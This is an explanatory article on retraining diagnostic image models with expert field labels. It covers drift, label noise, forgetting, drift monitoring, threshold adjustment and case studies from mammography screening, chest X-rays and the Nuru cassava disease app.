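# Retraining diagnostic image models on expert labels from the field: drift, label quality and the checking of updates

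## How a diagnostic image model is retrained on expert labels

A diagnostic image model is a computer program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal photograph, a tissue slide or a picture of a leaf, and outputs a score for how likely disease is to be present. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers give the network images that already have a diagnosis, called a label, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels.

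After a diagnostic image model goes into use, its maker or a hospital can retrain it by collecting field data (images from the places where people use the model), asking experts to label them, and updating the model's weights. Retraining can keep the model accurate as scanners, patients and diseases change. It can also make the model worse if the new labels are wrong or the images come from an unusual group of patients.

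### The retraining loop

*Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole retraining loop for a radiology department at Ohio State University. The model looks for brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere, on MRI scans. Each new scan goes automatically to the model, which marks the spots that it scores as metastases. The radiologist reading the scan clicks a button to see the marks over the images, and adds, edits or deletes them. A database stores the final marks. At intervals, a training server uses the new scans and their marks to train an updated model, which replaces the old one. The system tags each of the model's results with the version that produced it. A mark that a model proposes and an expert then accepts or corrects is called a pre-label.

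The group simulated the loop on past scans, using 93 labelled scans, then 155, then 217. At a setting where the model found 90% of the metastases, false marks fell from 14.2 per patient to 9.78 and then to 9.12, so most of the gain came with the first 62 extra scans. This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers tested each model on scans held back from its own set, and the three figures therefore come from different groups of patients.

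This loop leaves open whether the new labels are good enough to learn from and how to tell whether the new version is better. Both questions arise in all the cases that follow. In the Ohio design, radiologists may skip the review, and any mistake they let pass goes back into training as if it were true. This is the start of what later sections call error amplification. The steps that Dikici and colleagues list go straight from retraining to installation. A careful maker tests the new version between those steps, on images not used in training, and releases it only if it passes.

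### Sensitivity, specificity, threshold and AUC

Any such test needs a reference standard, the best available answer to whether disease is really there, such as a biopsy or the agreement of several experts. It also needs a threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as positive. Sensitivity is then the share of diseased cases that the model calls diseased, and specificity the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy. Suppose both are 90%, and the model reads 1,000 images of which 100 show disease:

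| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, a model that flags nine-tenths of the sick and a tenth of the healthy will give 90 true positives and 90 false ones, so a positive result is right only half the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same model would give 9 true positives and 99 false ones, and a positive result would be right one time in twelve.

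Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. This makes it useful for comparing models, but a poor guide to how a model performs at the threshold a clinic uses. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from hospital records rather than images. In the last round, they deliberately added a huge batch of corrupted data. Sensitivity fell from 0.824 to 0.428, while the AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but most septic patients now scored below the threshold.

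### Locked models, fine-tuning and forgetting

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output every time for the same input and does not change with use. A continual learning model has a defined process for changing its behaviour as new data arrive. Nearly all models in medical products on the market are locked. By June 2026 the US had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and Afdideh and colleagues note that such devices generally stay locked after authorisation. China's regulator, the NMPA, does not allow learning during use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a maker who adds training data must submit the new version for review if its performance differs from the last registered one by a statistically significant amount. In practice, makers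 therefore retrain models in steps, from one locked version to the next, and in the US they can agree some of those steps with the regulator in advance.

The next version of a model can be retrained from scratch or fine-tuned. Retraining from scratch starts with fresh weights and uses all the images, old and new. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, often on the new images alone. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, recommends fine-tuning when labels are scarce because it takes fewer resources. *ReclAIm* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring and repairing imaging models, adds that fine-tuning can work without the original training images, which a hospital may have no right to see.

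Fine-tuning can erase earlier skills. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) describes catastrophic forgetting as the abrupt loss of what a network learned on one task when it is then trained on another. Both tasks use the same weights, and ordinary training on the second task adjusts them to fit the new labels without protecting the weights that mattered for the first. A brain-scan model fine-tuned on scans from a new hospital may therefore improve on those scans and get worse on scans from the original hospital.

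Several methods reduce forgetting, and each has a drawback. *ReclAIm* keeps the new weights close to the old ones. *Stable-Drift* (Theofilou, Thota and colleagues, 2025) uses replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into the retraining. On chest CT scans for COVID-19 from different hospitals, its guided replay led to substantially less forgetting than plain fine-tuning or replay of random examples, but any replay requires keeping some of the old data. A third approach is to change only part of the network. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) tested this on models that outline structures in gynaecological scans. Changing only the region around the network's narrow middle layers preserved most of the old skill but taught the model little that was new. Wider changes taught it more, but forgetting rose sharply.

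Guan and colleagues call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. They also point out that forgetting harms future patients who resemble the old cases, including people with rare conditions that are absent from the new data. Testing only on the new hospital's images would miss that loss.

### Kinds of drift

The usual reason to retrain is drift, a change over time in the images, in how common a disease is, or in how experts define or label it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sorted mismatches between the training data and the data in use by what differs.

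The images may differ because a hospital buys a new scanner or changes its imaging protocol, or because the patients are older or younger than before. The disease may become more common, as in an outbreak, or less common, or it may begin to look different in the body. The labels may also change while the images and patients stay the same, either because a new guideline changes the threshold between mild and severe disease or because different people do the labelling, such as trainees instead of senior radiologists.

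These changes can occur together and mislead a model in ways that none would alone. In an example from Castro and colleagues, researchers train a prostate cancer model on sharp research scans of mostly younger men, and a clinic with weaker scanners then uses it on older men. Age and image quality are correlated in such data, so a model may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

The remedy depends on the kind of drift. When only the frequency of the disease has changed and developers know the new frequency, they can correct for it by reweighting the existing data, without new expert readings. Reweighting does not correct for a change in labelling, which may require experts to relabel some of the old images. If nobody notices the change, retraining will teach the model the new labelling habits, whether they are better or worse than the old ones. Even when performance has fallen,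 retraining is not always the best answer. Guan and colleagues cite comparisons on clinical prediction models in which simple recalibration, a rescaling of the scores, often did as well as more complex updates.

### Random and systematic errors in labels

An expert's reading of an image is a different kind of label from a laboratory result. Castro and colleagues point out that a model trained on expert readings learns to reproduce the labelling, which is only as accurate as the expert. Errors in labels, called label noise, can be random or systematic. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, trace random errors to causes such as fatigue, and systematic errors to inexperience, poor viewing conditions or a colleague's prior opinion.

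Hibi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in harm between random label errors and systematic ones, meaning false positives only or false negatives only. They put wrong labels into a set of 1,000 children's chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, and the AUC of a standard model fell by up to 14 points. The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because even for the "systematic" errors they chose at random which X-rays to mislabel, whereas real readers make mistakes on the confusing ones. They list this among the study's limitations.

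Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested label errors that were closer to real mistakes. They took nearly 90,000 training images of nine tissue classes from bowel cancer slides and corrupted the labels in two ways: at random, or by drawing each wrong label from the classes that were plausible for that image according to another network's predictions. With half the labels wrong, standard training reached 93.0% accuracy under random noise and 76.3% under image-dependent noise. With a fifth wrong, it reached 91.3% under random noise and 93.4% under image-dependent noise.

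Simple counting probably explains most of this. If half the labels for one tissue are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over eight other classes, each wrong class gets only about 6% of the labels, far fewer than the right one. If the errors all go to one similar-looking class, that class can get nearly as many labels as the right one. At 20% noise, the right class has far more labels than any other in both cases.

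These scores also depended on stopping the training in time. Networks tend to learn the broad patterns first and memorise individual wrong labels later. When Ma and colleagues let training at 50% noise run to its end, accuracy dropped to between 52% and 57% for both kinds.

### Why test images are kept apart

Developers split their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights. They use the validation set, which the FDA prefers to call tuning data, to make choices during development, such as when to stop training or which of several candidates to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how the finished model will do on images it has not seen. A model can memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, because a developer who tries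 twenty versions and keeps the one with the best test score has partly selected for luck.

Keeping the training, validation and test sets separate does not protect against errors that all three share. Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, trained a model to draw boxes around calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays. Doubling the area of every training box reduced the model's detection score on accurate test labels from 0.77 to 0.24. When the test boxes had the same error as the training boxes, the score showed no significant drop, even with boxes sixty times too large, because the model had learned the error and the test counted it as correct.

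The scoring rule exaggerates the first of those falls. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box exceeded half of the area that the two covered together, so a perfectly centred box with twice the true box's area would just fail. But the masking is real, and it applies to any retraining project whose test and training labels come from the same experts. Hibi and colleagues consider a bias shared by every reader nearly impossible to train away, and they advise testing on images from elsewhere to find it.

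Testing two versions of a model on patients excluded from training may still not show whether the new one is better. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, a commercial model that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, from CT scans. Version 2 added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the scan. Its developers trained it on the same group of patients as version 1, so the update changed the design but used no new field labels. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed to training. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for nearly 95% of them. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 identified 34. The plausible range for the difference in sensitivity ran from 1.2 points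 worse to 9.1 points better for version 2. Version 2 passed because the rule set in advance required only good evidence that it was no more than 10 points worse.

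## When the images change: chest X-rays and mammograms after deployment

The machines that make the images keep changing after a model is locked. Between 2016 and 2019, the breast-screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines. Researchers later ran Mia, a commercial AI model that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on 55,916 screens from those years. With the model and its threshold unchanged, Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women for further tests each month on the old software, and 24% to 39% on the new. Human readers of the same images hardly changed their recall rate, and they found at least as large a share of the cancers as before.

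The researchers used the image headers, the technical notes that a scanner attaches to each file, to date the jump to the upgrade on each machine. They did not work out which of the upgrade's several possible effects on the image was responsible. According to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, AI companies mostly design their products for images that the machine has already processed to suit the human eye, because clinics rarely keep the raw data for long. That processing can reduce noise, sharpen edges and adjust contrast, so an upgrade can alter every image without causing radiologists any difficulty.

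Mia also had a the wrong threshold for Grampian, apart from the trouble with the upgrade. At the threshold its maker had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of all the women, while the service itself recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the main fault was the threshold. The maker then set one threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. On the 45,444 screens not used to set these thresholds, recalls fell from 48.3% to 13.0% and sensitivity from 98.3% to 91.4%. Mia would have recalled about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 more of the 303 cancers. These results come from one product at one centre, in a version now several years old. So few cancers had turned up after the upgrade that the maker needed 35 extra ones to set the second threshold.

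Newer models have the same weakness. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The model recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older type of Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the type Grampian used.

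### How to detect a change

Guan and colleagues treat monitoring as a comparison between an older baseline batch of cases and a recent one. A hospital can compare the images, the model's outputs, or the model's accuracy.

An X-ray has far too many pixels to compare directly, so a neural network first reduces each image to a few hundred numbers, called features, which record roughly what it looks like. A statistical distance then measures how far apart the two batches lie. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

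MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the recent batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

The similarity score is near 1 for two images with almost the same features and near 0 for two very different ones. If both batches come from the same source, an image resembles the other batch as much as its own, and the distance between the batches is near zero. It is rarely exactly zero, so the computer also estimates how large a distance chance alone would produce. It pools all the images, splits them at random into two new batches, computes the distance again, and does this, say, 999 times. If 9 of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the monitor raises an alarm.

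This method needs no labels and can run the same day, but an alarm doesn't show what caused the change or whether the model still works. A monitor that always compares this month with a recent one can miss a slow change because the baseline drifts too, while one that compares every month with the same summer batch may raise an alarm each winter.

Monitoring the outputs is simpler. Each week, the hospital plots the share of images that the model marks as positive on a control chart, with upper and lower limits based on earlier weeks. In Grampian, such a chart would have shown the upgrade quickly. A rise in the positive rate can also mean that more people are ill, but comparing it with the human readers' recall rate helps distinguish the two causes. The chart also misses errors that cancel out, because a model that overlooks ten more cancers and raises ten more false alarms has the same positive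 rate as before.

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy directly only on labelled cases. It draws a sample, obtains a reference standard for each case, and recomputes sensitivity and specificity. This is slow and expensive, and a cancer that everyone missed may not be found until the next screening round, which in Britain is three years later. The sample also has to include images that the model classified as negative. When a tool reports normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, there are no radiologists' reports to audit in the usual way. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes one remedy, in which radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal.

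If a new guideline changes who counts as diseased, only labelled cases will show the loss of accuracy, because the images and the scores stay the same.

### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared these methods on 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. Their model, fine-tuned on 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016 and not updated afterwards, scored each X-ray for 14 findings. To look for drift, they repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between the two. They widened the periods when there were too few patients.

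When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, radiologists quickly began seeing many more patients with hazy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon, and fewer with other illnesses. The model's average AUC barely changed, but a test that combined the image features with the model's 14 scores detected the first wave, with some delay, and also detected its end.

These data are not enough to conclude that the model coped well with COVID-19, because COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings and the AUC measured only whether the model could still rank X-rays for those findings. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that this kind of automatic labelling can go wrong when the patients change. An average over 14 findings can also hide changes in single findings. When the group altered the mix of hospital sites in a separate experiment, the average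 scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for single findings were more likely to change.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by replacing part of the recent batch with patients of one kind. Replacing 5% of the batch with patients aged 18 to 35 set off the combined test, but with patients over 65 it took 30%. This is partly because the groups differed in size. Young adults made up 6% of all patients, so replacing 5% of the batch nearly doubles their share, to about 11%. The over-65s made up 62%, so replacing 30% of the batch raises their share only to about 73%. Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, who were the majority, than extra outpatients. A hospital that relies on such a monitor may notice a change in one group of patients much sooner than in another.

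### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

The Canadian experiment left open how much can be learned about a model's accuracy from an alarm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested this on two public chest X-ray models. The last layer of each model computes disease scores as weighted sums of about a thousand features, so some changes to the features cancel out. The group made only changes of this kind, and every score stayed the same to at least twelve decimal places. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the scores raised none. The feature monitor had detected a real change, but one that could not have affected any diagnosis.

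The same group then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation at different strengths. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the score monitor in 52%. They also checked which signals predicted how much the model's probabilities would worsen. The feature signals did no better than guessing the average, while the shift in the model's mean probability cut the prediction error by about half. However, a feature signal was the best predictor of loss of AUC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of failure it most wants to catch before it chooses which signals to monitor.

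These alterations were artificial, and both models were mediocre on these X-rays, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. Badea and colleagues repeated the work with two somewhat better models, and the feature monitor again raised alarms although the scores had not changed. They also changed the features just enough to raise the scores, which made the probabilities less accurate. The score monitor detected all of the larger changes, but the feature monitor detected none.

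### How many images a check needs

Only the largest changes can be detected in small batches. When Kore and colleagues replaced some of the X-rays in batches of 500 with X-rays of men, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the batch. With batches of 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. COVID-19 was detectable in batches of 500, presumably because it changed the X-rays so much. A large hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, and an alarm may then come too late to be useful.

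Labelled checks need even more images when the disease is rare. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's model on live screening at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024 without letting it influence any decision. They had set its threshold on mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks and 3,678 screens, the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. With that many screens, a combined recall rate of 12% is accurate to about one percentage point, so two weeks were enough to reveal the problem.

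They were not nearly enough to measure sensitivity. The whole live study, 9,266 screens, contained 73 detected cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 to 200 to pin down sensitivity to within five points for any one group of women. At the study's own cancer rate, that means 19,000 to 25,000 screens. (Their estimate is 10,000 to 15,000, which looks too low.)

The group raised the threshold based on the recall rate alone, and recalls fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. They had aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The first service just met that target, and the second missed it by more than three points. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older mammograms, which suggests that the model still ranked women as well as before and that the threshold was the right thing to change.

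### The 91% figure

The often-quoted finding that 91% of AI models get worse with age does not show that nearly every diagnostic model will soon need retraining, because the study behind it tested no diagnostic models. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model with each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. The researchers then simulated thousands of deployments: they trained a model on one year of data, let a random number of days pass, and divided its error on the new data by its error at the start. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

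The figure is therefore a proportion of pairs in a collection that the researchers put together, and four-fifths of that collection concerns flights and shares. Predicting tomorrow's share price from a table of numbers is very different from finding a tumour in an image. Vela and colleagues do not state how large a decline had to be to count. They also left out datasets with abrupt changes, which are what a scanner upgrade produces. Diagnostic tools also differ from one another. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, point out that the effectiveness of AI in pathology varies with its purpose and where people use it.

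Another result from the same experiments is more useful to a hospital. On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network did well for about a year and then failed badly. Vela and colleagues concluded that data drift alone is not enough to explain a failure or justify retraining.

### Repairs other than retraining

The first job after an alarm is to find the cause. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, people usually have to read the logs and look closely at particular groups of cases, because detecting drift does not reveal its source.

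Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 of its own imaging models, most of which outline organs or process scans and do not diagnose disease. The weekly number of scans reaching one model fell to zero because someone had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, and the hospital's software no longer recognised it and stopped sending it to the model. The team updated the routing rules and did not change the model. Another model's count fell to zero after a change in the computer systems, and the clinic withdrew that model permanently because it already had an alternative.

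An input can also arrive with the wrong values. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model that predicts hospital admissions from patient records, and its monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) includes a simulation of the model's predictions with and without a correction to those results. For images, the equivalent correction is to restore the old scanner setting. Retraining on the altered images would fit the model to a fault, and the model could go wrong again once someone fixed the scanner. In Grampian, the upgrade did not hinder the human readers, so there was little reason to reverse it.

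Moving the threshold suits a model that still ranks patients well but whose scores have all shifted up or down, as in Grampian and London. A new version of the AI can shift the scores in the same way. Moving the threshold cannot correct a poor ranking, but it needs far fewer labelled cases than retraining. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model cannot lose anything it has learned.

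Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found both situations in one Swiss screening programme. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial model that scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. For each machine they compared a common threshold of 23 with the threshold that gave the best sum of sensitivity and specificity on that machine:

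| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold | Sensitivity of two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% | 94.3% |

Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third. On the Philips machine, they raised the number of cancers flagged from 23 of 35 to 27, well short of the 33 the radiologists found. Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a machine. The numbers are small, and the group chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. The comparison also favours the radiologists, because a cancer that only the AI would have noticed counts only if it was found within a year. According to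 an executive at the maker, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so retraining with Philips images would be the obvious next step.

Kelly and colleagues similarly expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate drift, and retraining to become necessary when the way images are taken changes substantially. Yousef and colleagues want the thresholds for escalating a problem and the human oversight of the model to be settled in advance for each use.

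In tests, *ReclAIm*, the monitoring and repair system from the previous section, fine-tuned 8 of 18 models without anyone looking for the cause of their lower accuracy. It does this whenever any of a model's accuracy measures falls by more than 5%. For six of the eight, the "new" images were a random share of the same collection as the old ones, so there was no drift over time to correct. One of those six, a model for chest CT scans, had correctly identified 92% of the images in one of its two classes, but it identified only 17.5% of the new images in that class. An unlucky sample is unlikely to explain such a large fall, and a person who looked into it might have found a fault in the training or in how the developers had divided the data. The model's scores recovered after fine-tuning, but the cause of the fall remained unexplained.

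## Cassava disease: a phone app trained on field labels

PlantVillage Nuru is a free Android app that diagnoses disease in cassava, a root crop that feeds more than 500 million people in Africa. Pennsylvania State University and the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) launched it in 2018. The user points a phone at a leaf, and the app, which works offline, draws boxes around the leaflets where it detects disease. The app's makers cannot control the camera, the light or the variety of plant, whereas a hospital owns a few scanners and can look up when each had an upgrade.

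The cassava model mainly detects two virus diseases and damage from a pest, the green mite. Mosaic disease distorts the leaves and is fairly easy to see. Brown streak disease ruins the edible roots but may leave only faint marks on the older leaves, or none. Farmers grow cassava from stem cuttings, so a farmer who takes cuttings from an infected plant that looks healthy also plants the virus.

Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) report in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* that IITA's experts selected and annotated 2,756 leaf images from field sites in coastal Tanzania to train the model. Of these, 860 showed leaves without symptoms, and each of five diseases and pests had between 309 and 415 images. Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019) give a different total for the phone model, 2,415, in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease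 Diagnosis*. They write that the experts picked the images with the most severe symptoms, to see whether a model trained on the clearest examples could recognise milder ones. Three experts agreed on each label.

The model did poorly on mild symptoms. Ramcharan and colleagues used a Samsung phone to photograph 120 diseased leaves in a field, half with pronounced symptoms and half with mild ones. On held-back images from the original collection, taken with a Sony camera, the model detected 68% of the diseased leaflets. On the phone photographs, it detected 39% of those with pronounced symptoms and 17% of those with mild ones. Its precision, the share of its positive calls that were right, held up better, at 92% for pronounced symptoms and 75% for mild ones.

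The app showed a box only when the model's confidence reached 85%, which is a high threshold. The group recommends tuning the model for sensitivity and concludes that a model needs images of mild infection to learn to detect it. Mild cases of different virus diseases can look alike even to experts, so the group suggests confirming the labels for mild cases with a virus test.

### Experts compared with virus tests

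Mrisho and colleagues measured how often the experts' labels were right. Two experts examined 75 plants of five varieties, looking at one leaf from the top of each plant and one from the bottom, and a laboratory tested the same leaves for the viruses. The experts were right about mosaic disease in 95% of the plants and about brown streak in 81%. The brown streak results were:

| | Virus found | No virus found | Total |
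|---|---|---|---|
| Experts saw brown streak | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Experts saw no brown streak | 9 | 26 | 35 |
| Total | 44 | 31 | 75 |

The experts' sensitivity was therefore 80% and their specificity 84%. About one in four of the plants they considered free of brown streak were infected (9 of 35).

A model that copied these experts perfectly would miss the same 9 infected plants and raise the same 5 false alarms, but it would score 100% if its developers tested it against the experts' labels. A model that diagnosed every plant correctly would score only 81% on that test, so the developers would reject the better model.

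Most of the experts' misses were latent infections, in which the plant carries the virus but shows few or no symptoms. Asking more experts or collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove these errors. The labels on the diseased training images are probably better than these figures suggest, because the experts chose leaves with obvious symptoms. The labels on the 860 images of symptomless leaves are less certain, because some of those leaves may have come from infected plants.

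How much this matters depends on what the farmer wants to know. An expert's label is a reasonable standard for whether a leaf shows symptoms. But a farmer choosing which plants to take cuttings from needs to know whether a plant is infected, and only the virus test can show that.

A cheaper virus test could supply better labels. Flauzino, Sanli and colleagues (2026), in *Electrochemical lateral flow assay with ELISA-level performance for detecting plant diseases*, describe a paper-strip test that a phone reads in the field in as little as 10 minutes. They expect it to cost less than a dollar in quantity. They argue that models trained on labels based on the visible signs of brown streak inherit the errors in those labels. They photographed 109 leaves and labelled each photograph with the strip-test result from the same leaf. After training on 87 of the photographs, their model classified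 19 of the other 22 correctly.

With only 22 test images, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 95%. The strip test is also imperfect, with an AUC of 0.89 against the laboratory virus test. Flauzino and colleagues did not follow plants over time and do not claim the model can detect brown streak before symptoms appear.

### One plant, six leaves

A label can also be wrong for a photograph of one leaf even though it is correct for the whole plant. In another experiment, Mrisho and colleagues had experts choose 15 plants with each of the three conditions and 5 without symptoms. They pointed Nuru at six leaves on each plant, three upper and three lower, and counted a reading as correct if it matched the diagnosis of the whole plant. Nuru's readings were correct for 19 of 90 leaves (21%) from plants with brown streak, 59% from plants with mosaic and 56% from plants with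 mites.

The 21% is low mostly because the model missed visible disease, and partly because some labels did not match how the leaves looked. Experts who examined photographs of the same leaves recognised brown streak in only 74%, because some leaves on a diseased plant look normal. About 23 of the 90 leaves therefore had a label that their appearance did not support. Nuru detected the disease in fewer than a third of the other 67 or so.

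The mismatch would do more damage in retraining. If a developer added those 90 photographs to the training set, labelled with the plant's diagnosis, about a quarter of them would train the model to call a normal-looking leaf diseased. These errors would follow a pattern, because brown streak usually shows on the lower leaves and mite damage on the upper ones. A developer can avoid these errors by recording two labels, one for what the leaf shows and one for whether the plant is infected.

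Nuru was more accurate when it read more leaves. Of the 15 plants with brown streak, it identified none from one upper leaf, 4 (27%) from three upper leaves and 11 (73%) from all six leaves. With six leaves, it also identified 14 of 15 plants with mosaic disease and 14 of 15 with mites. The app now prompts users to scan six leaves.

The gain came from checking six leaves per plant, while the model's accuracy on each leaf stayed the same. If Nuru has a 21% chance of detecting brown streak on each leaf, and one positive leaf is enough, the chance that it misses all six is 0.79⁶, or about 24%. It would then detect about 76% of the plants, close to the 73% observed.

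If one positive leaf is enough to call a plant diseased, checking more leaves also raises the chance of a false alarm. Nuru was wrong on about 3 of the 30 leaves from the five symptomless plants, so under that rule it would have wrongly classed between one and three of the five as diseased. Mrisho and colleagues give six-leaf results only for the diseased plants, so the actual false-alarm rate with six leaves is unknown.

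### Two versions on the same 170 images

IITA built a fixed test of 170 leaf photographs to compare people and versions of the app. The photographs came from a cassava farm in Mkuranga, a district south of Dar es Salaam, and ten experts agreed on the diagnosis for each. The researchers pointed each phone at a laptop that showed a new photograph every 15 seconds. They had already checked that Nuru did about as well on a screen as in the field.

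| Phone | Version of March 2018 | Version of June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tecno Camon CM | 34% | 68% |
| Huawei P10 | 54% | – |
| Infinix Hot 5 | 41% | – |
| Samsung Galaxy 4 | 30% | – |
| Huawei P30 | – | 68% |
| Infinix Hot 7 | – | 63% |
| Tecno Spark3 Pro | – | 63% |
| Samsung Galaxy A10 | – | 62% |
| Average | 40% | 65% |

Trained extension officers (advisers who visit farms) averaged 49% on the same photographs, and trained researchers averaged 86%. Nuru had gone from scoring somewhat lower than the officers to scoring clearly higher.

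Both versions were tested on the same images with the same answers, so an easier test cannot explain the improvement, but different phones might. In 2018, a single version of the app scored from 30% to 54% depending on the phone. That 24-point spread is almost as large as the average gain between the versions, which was 25 points. Three of the four phones used in 2018 were no longer in use by 2020, and newer phones tend to have better cameras.

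The best evidence that the new version was better is that the score doubled on the Tecno Camon CM, the only phone in both columns. The gain is far too large to be luck in the choice of 170 images. New cameras can hardly be the main explanation either, because this older phone tied for the highest score in 2020. But this is one phone model, apparently tested once with each version. Running the 2018 version on the 2020 phones as well would have separated the effect of the software from that of the camera.

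The set also has no images of healthy leaves, which is a less obvious weakness. It contains 69 images of brown streak, 51 of mite damage, 30 of mosaic disease, 8 of mixed infections, 8 of other conditions and 4 that nobody could diagnose. A version that reported disease more readily would gain points for every extra case it caught and lose none for false alarms on healthy plants. Low sensitivity had been the model's main fault in the 2019 field test, so a lower confidence threshold alone might have produced part of the improvement.

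The images also came from one farm, in the same coastal region as the training images, so a gain there may not carry over to western Kenya or Cambodia. Because the reference answers are expert readings, the test measures how well Nuru recognises visible symptoms, not how well it detects infection. Using a test set twice is less of a concern than using it many times. Test-set reuse comes up again with the Moscow mammography model.

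### Where new training images came from

The improvement is weaker evidence for retraining because it is unclear what the developers had added. Mrisho and colleagues write only that they keep improving the model as more data become available. CGIAR's *Nuru mobile phone app is being scaled out to help farmers* (2020), published two months before the new version, mentions over 5,000 images of diseased cassava. If those images were the training set, it had nearly doubled. But the article says the app looks things up in the images, which is not how a trained network works, so the figure may refer to something else.

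The same article reports that users had sent in more than 16,000 reports from 60 countries, with about four images each, so the database probably held more than 60,000 images. If both figures are right, over nine-tenths of the users' images were not in the training set. That would not be surprising, since an expert has to spend time on each image before it is useful for training.

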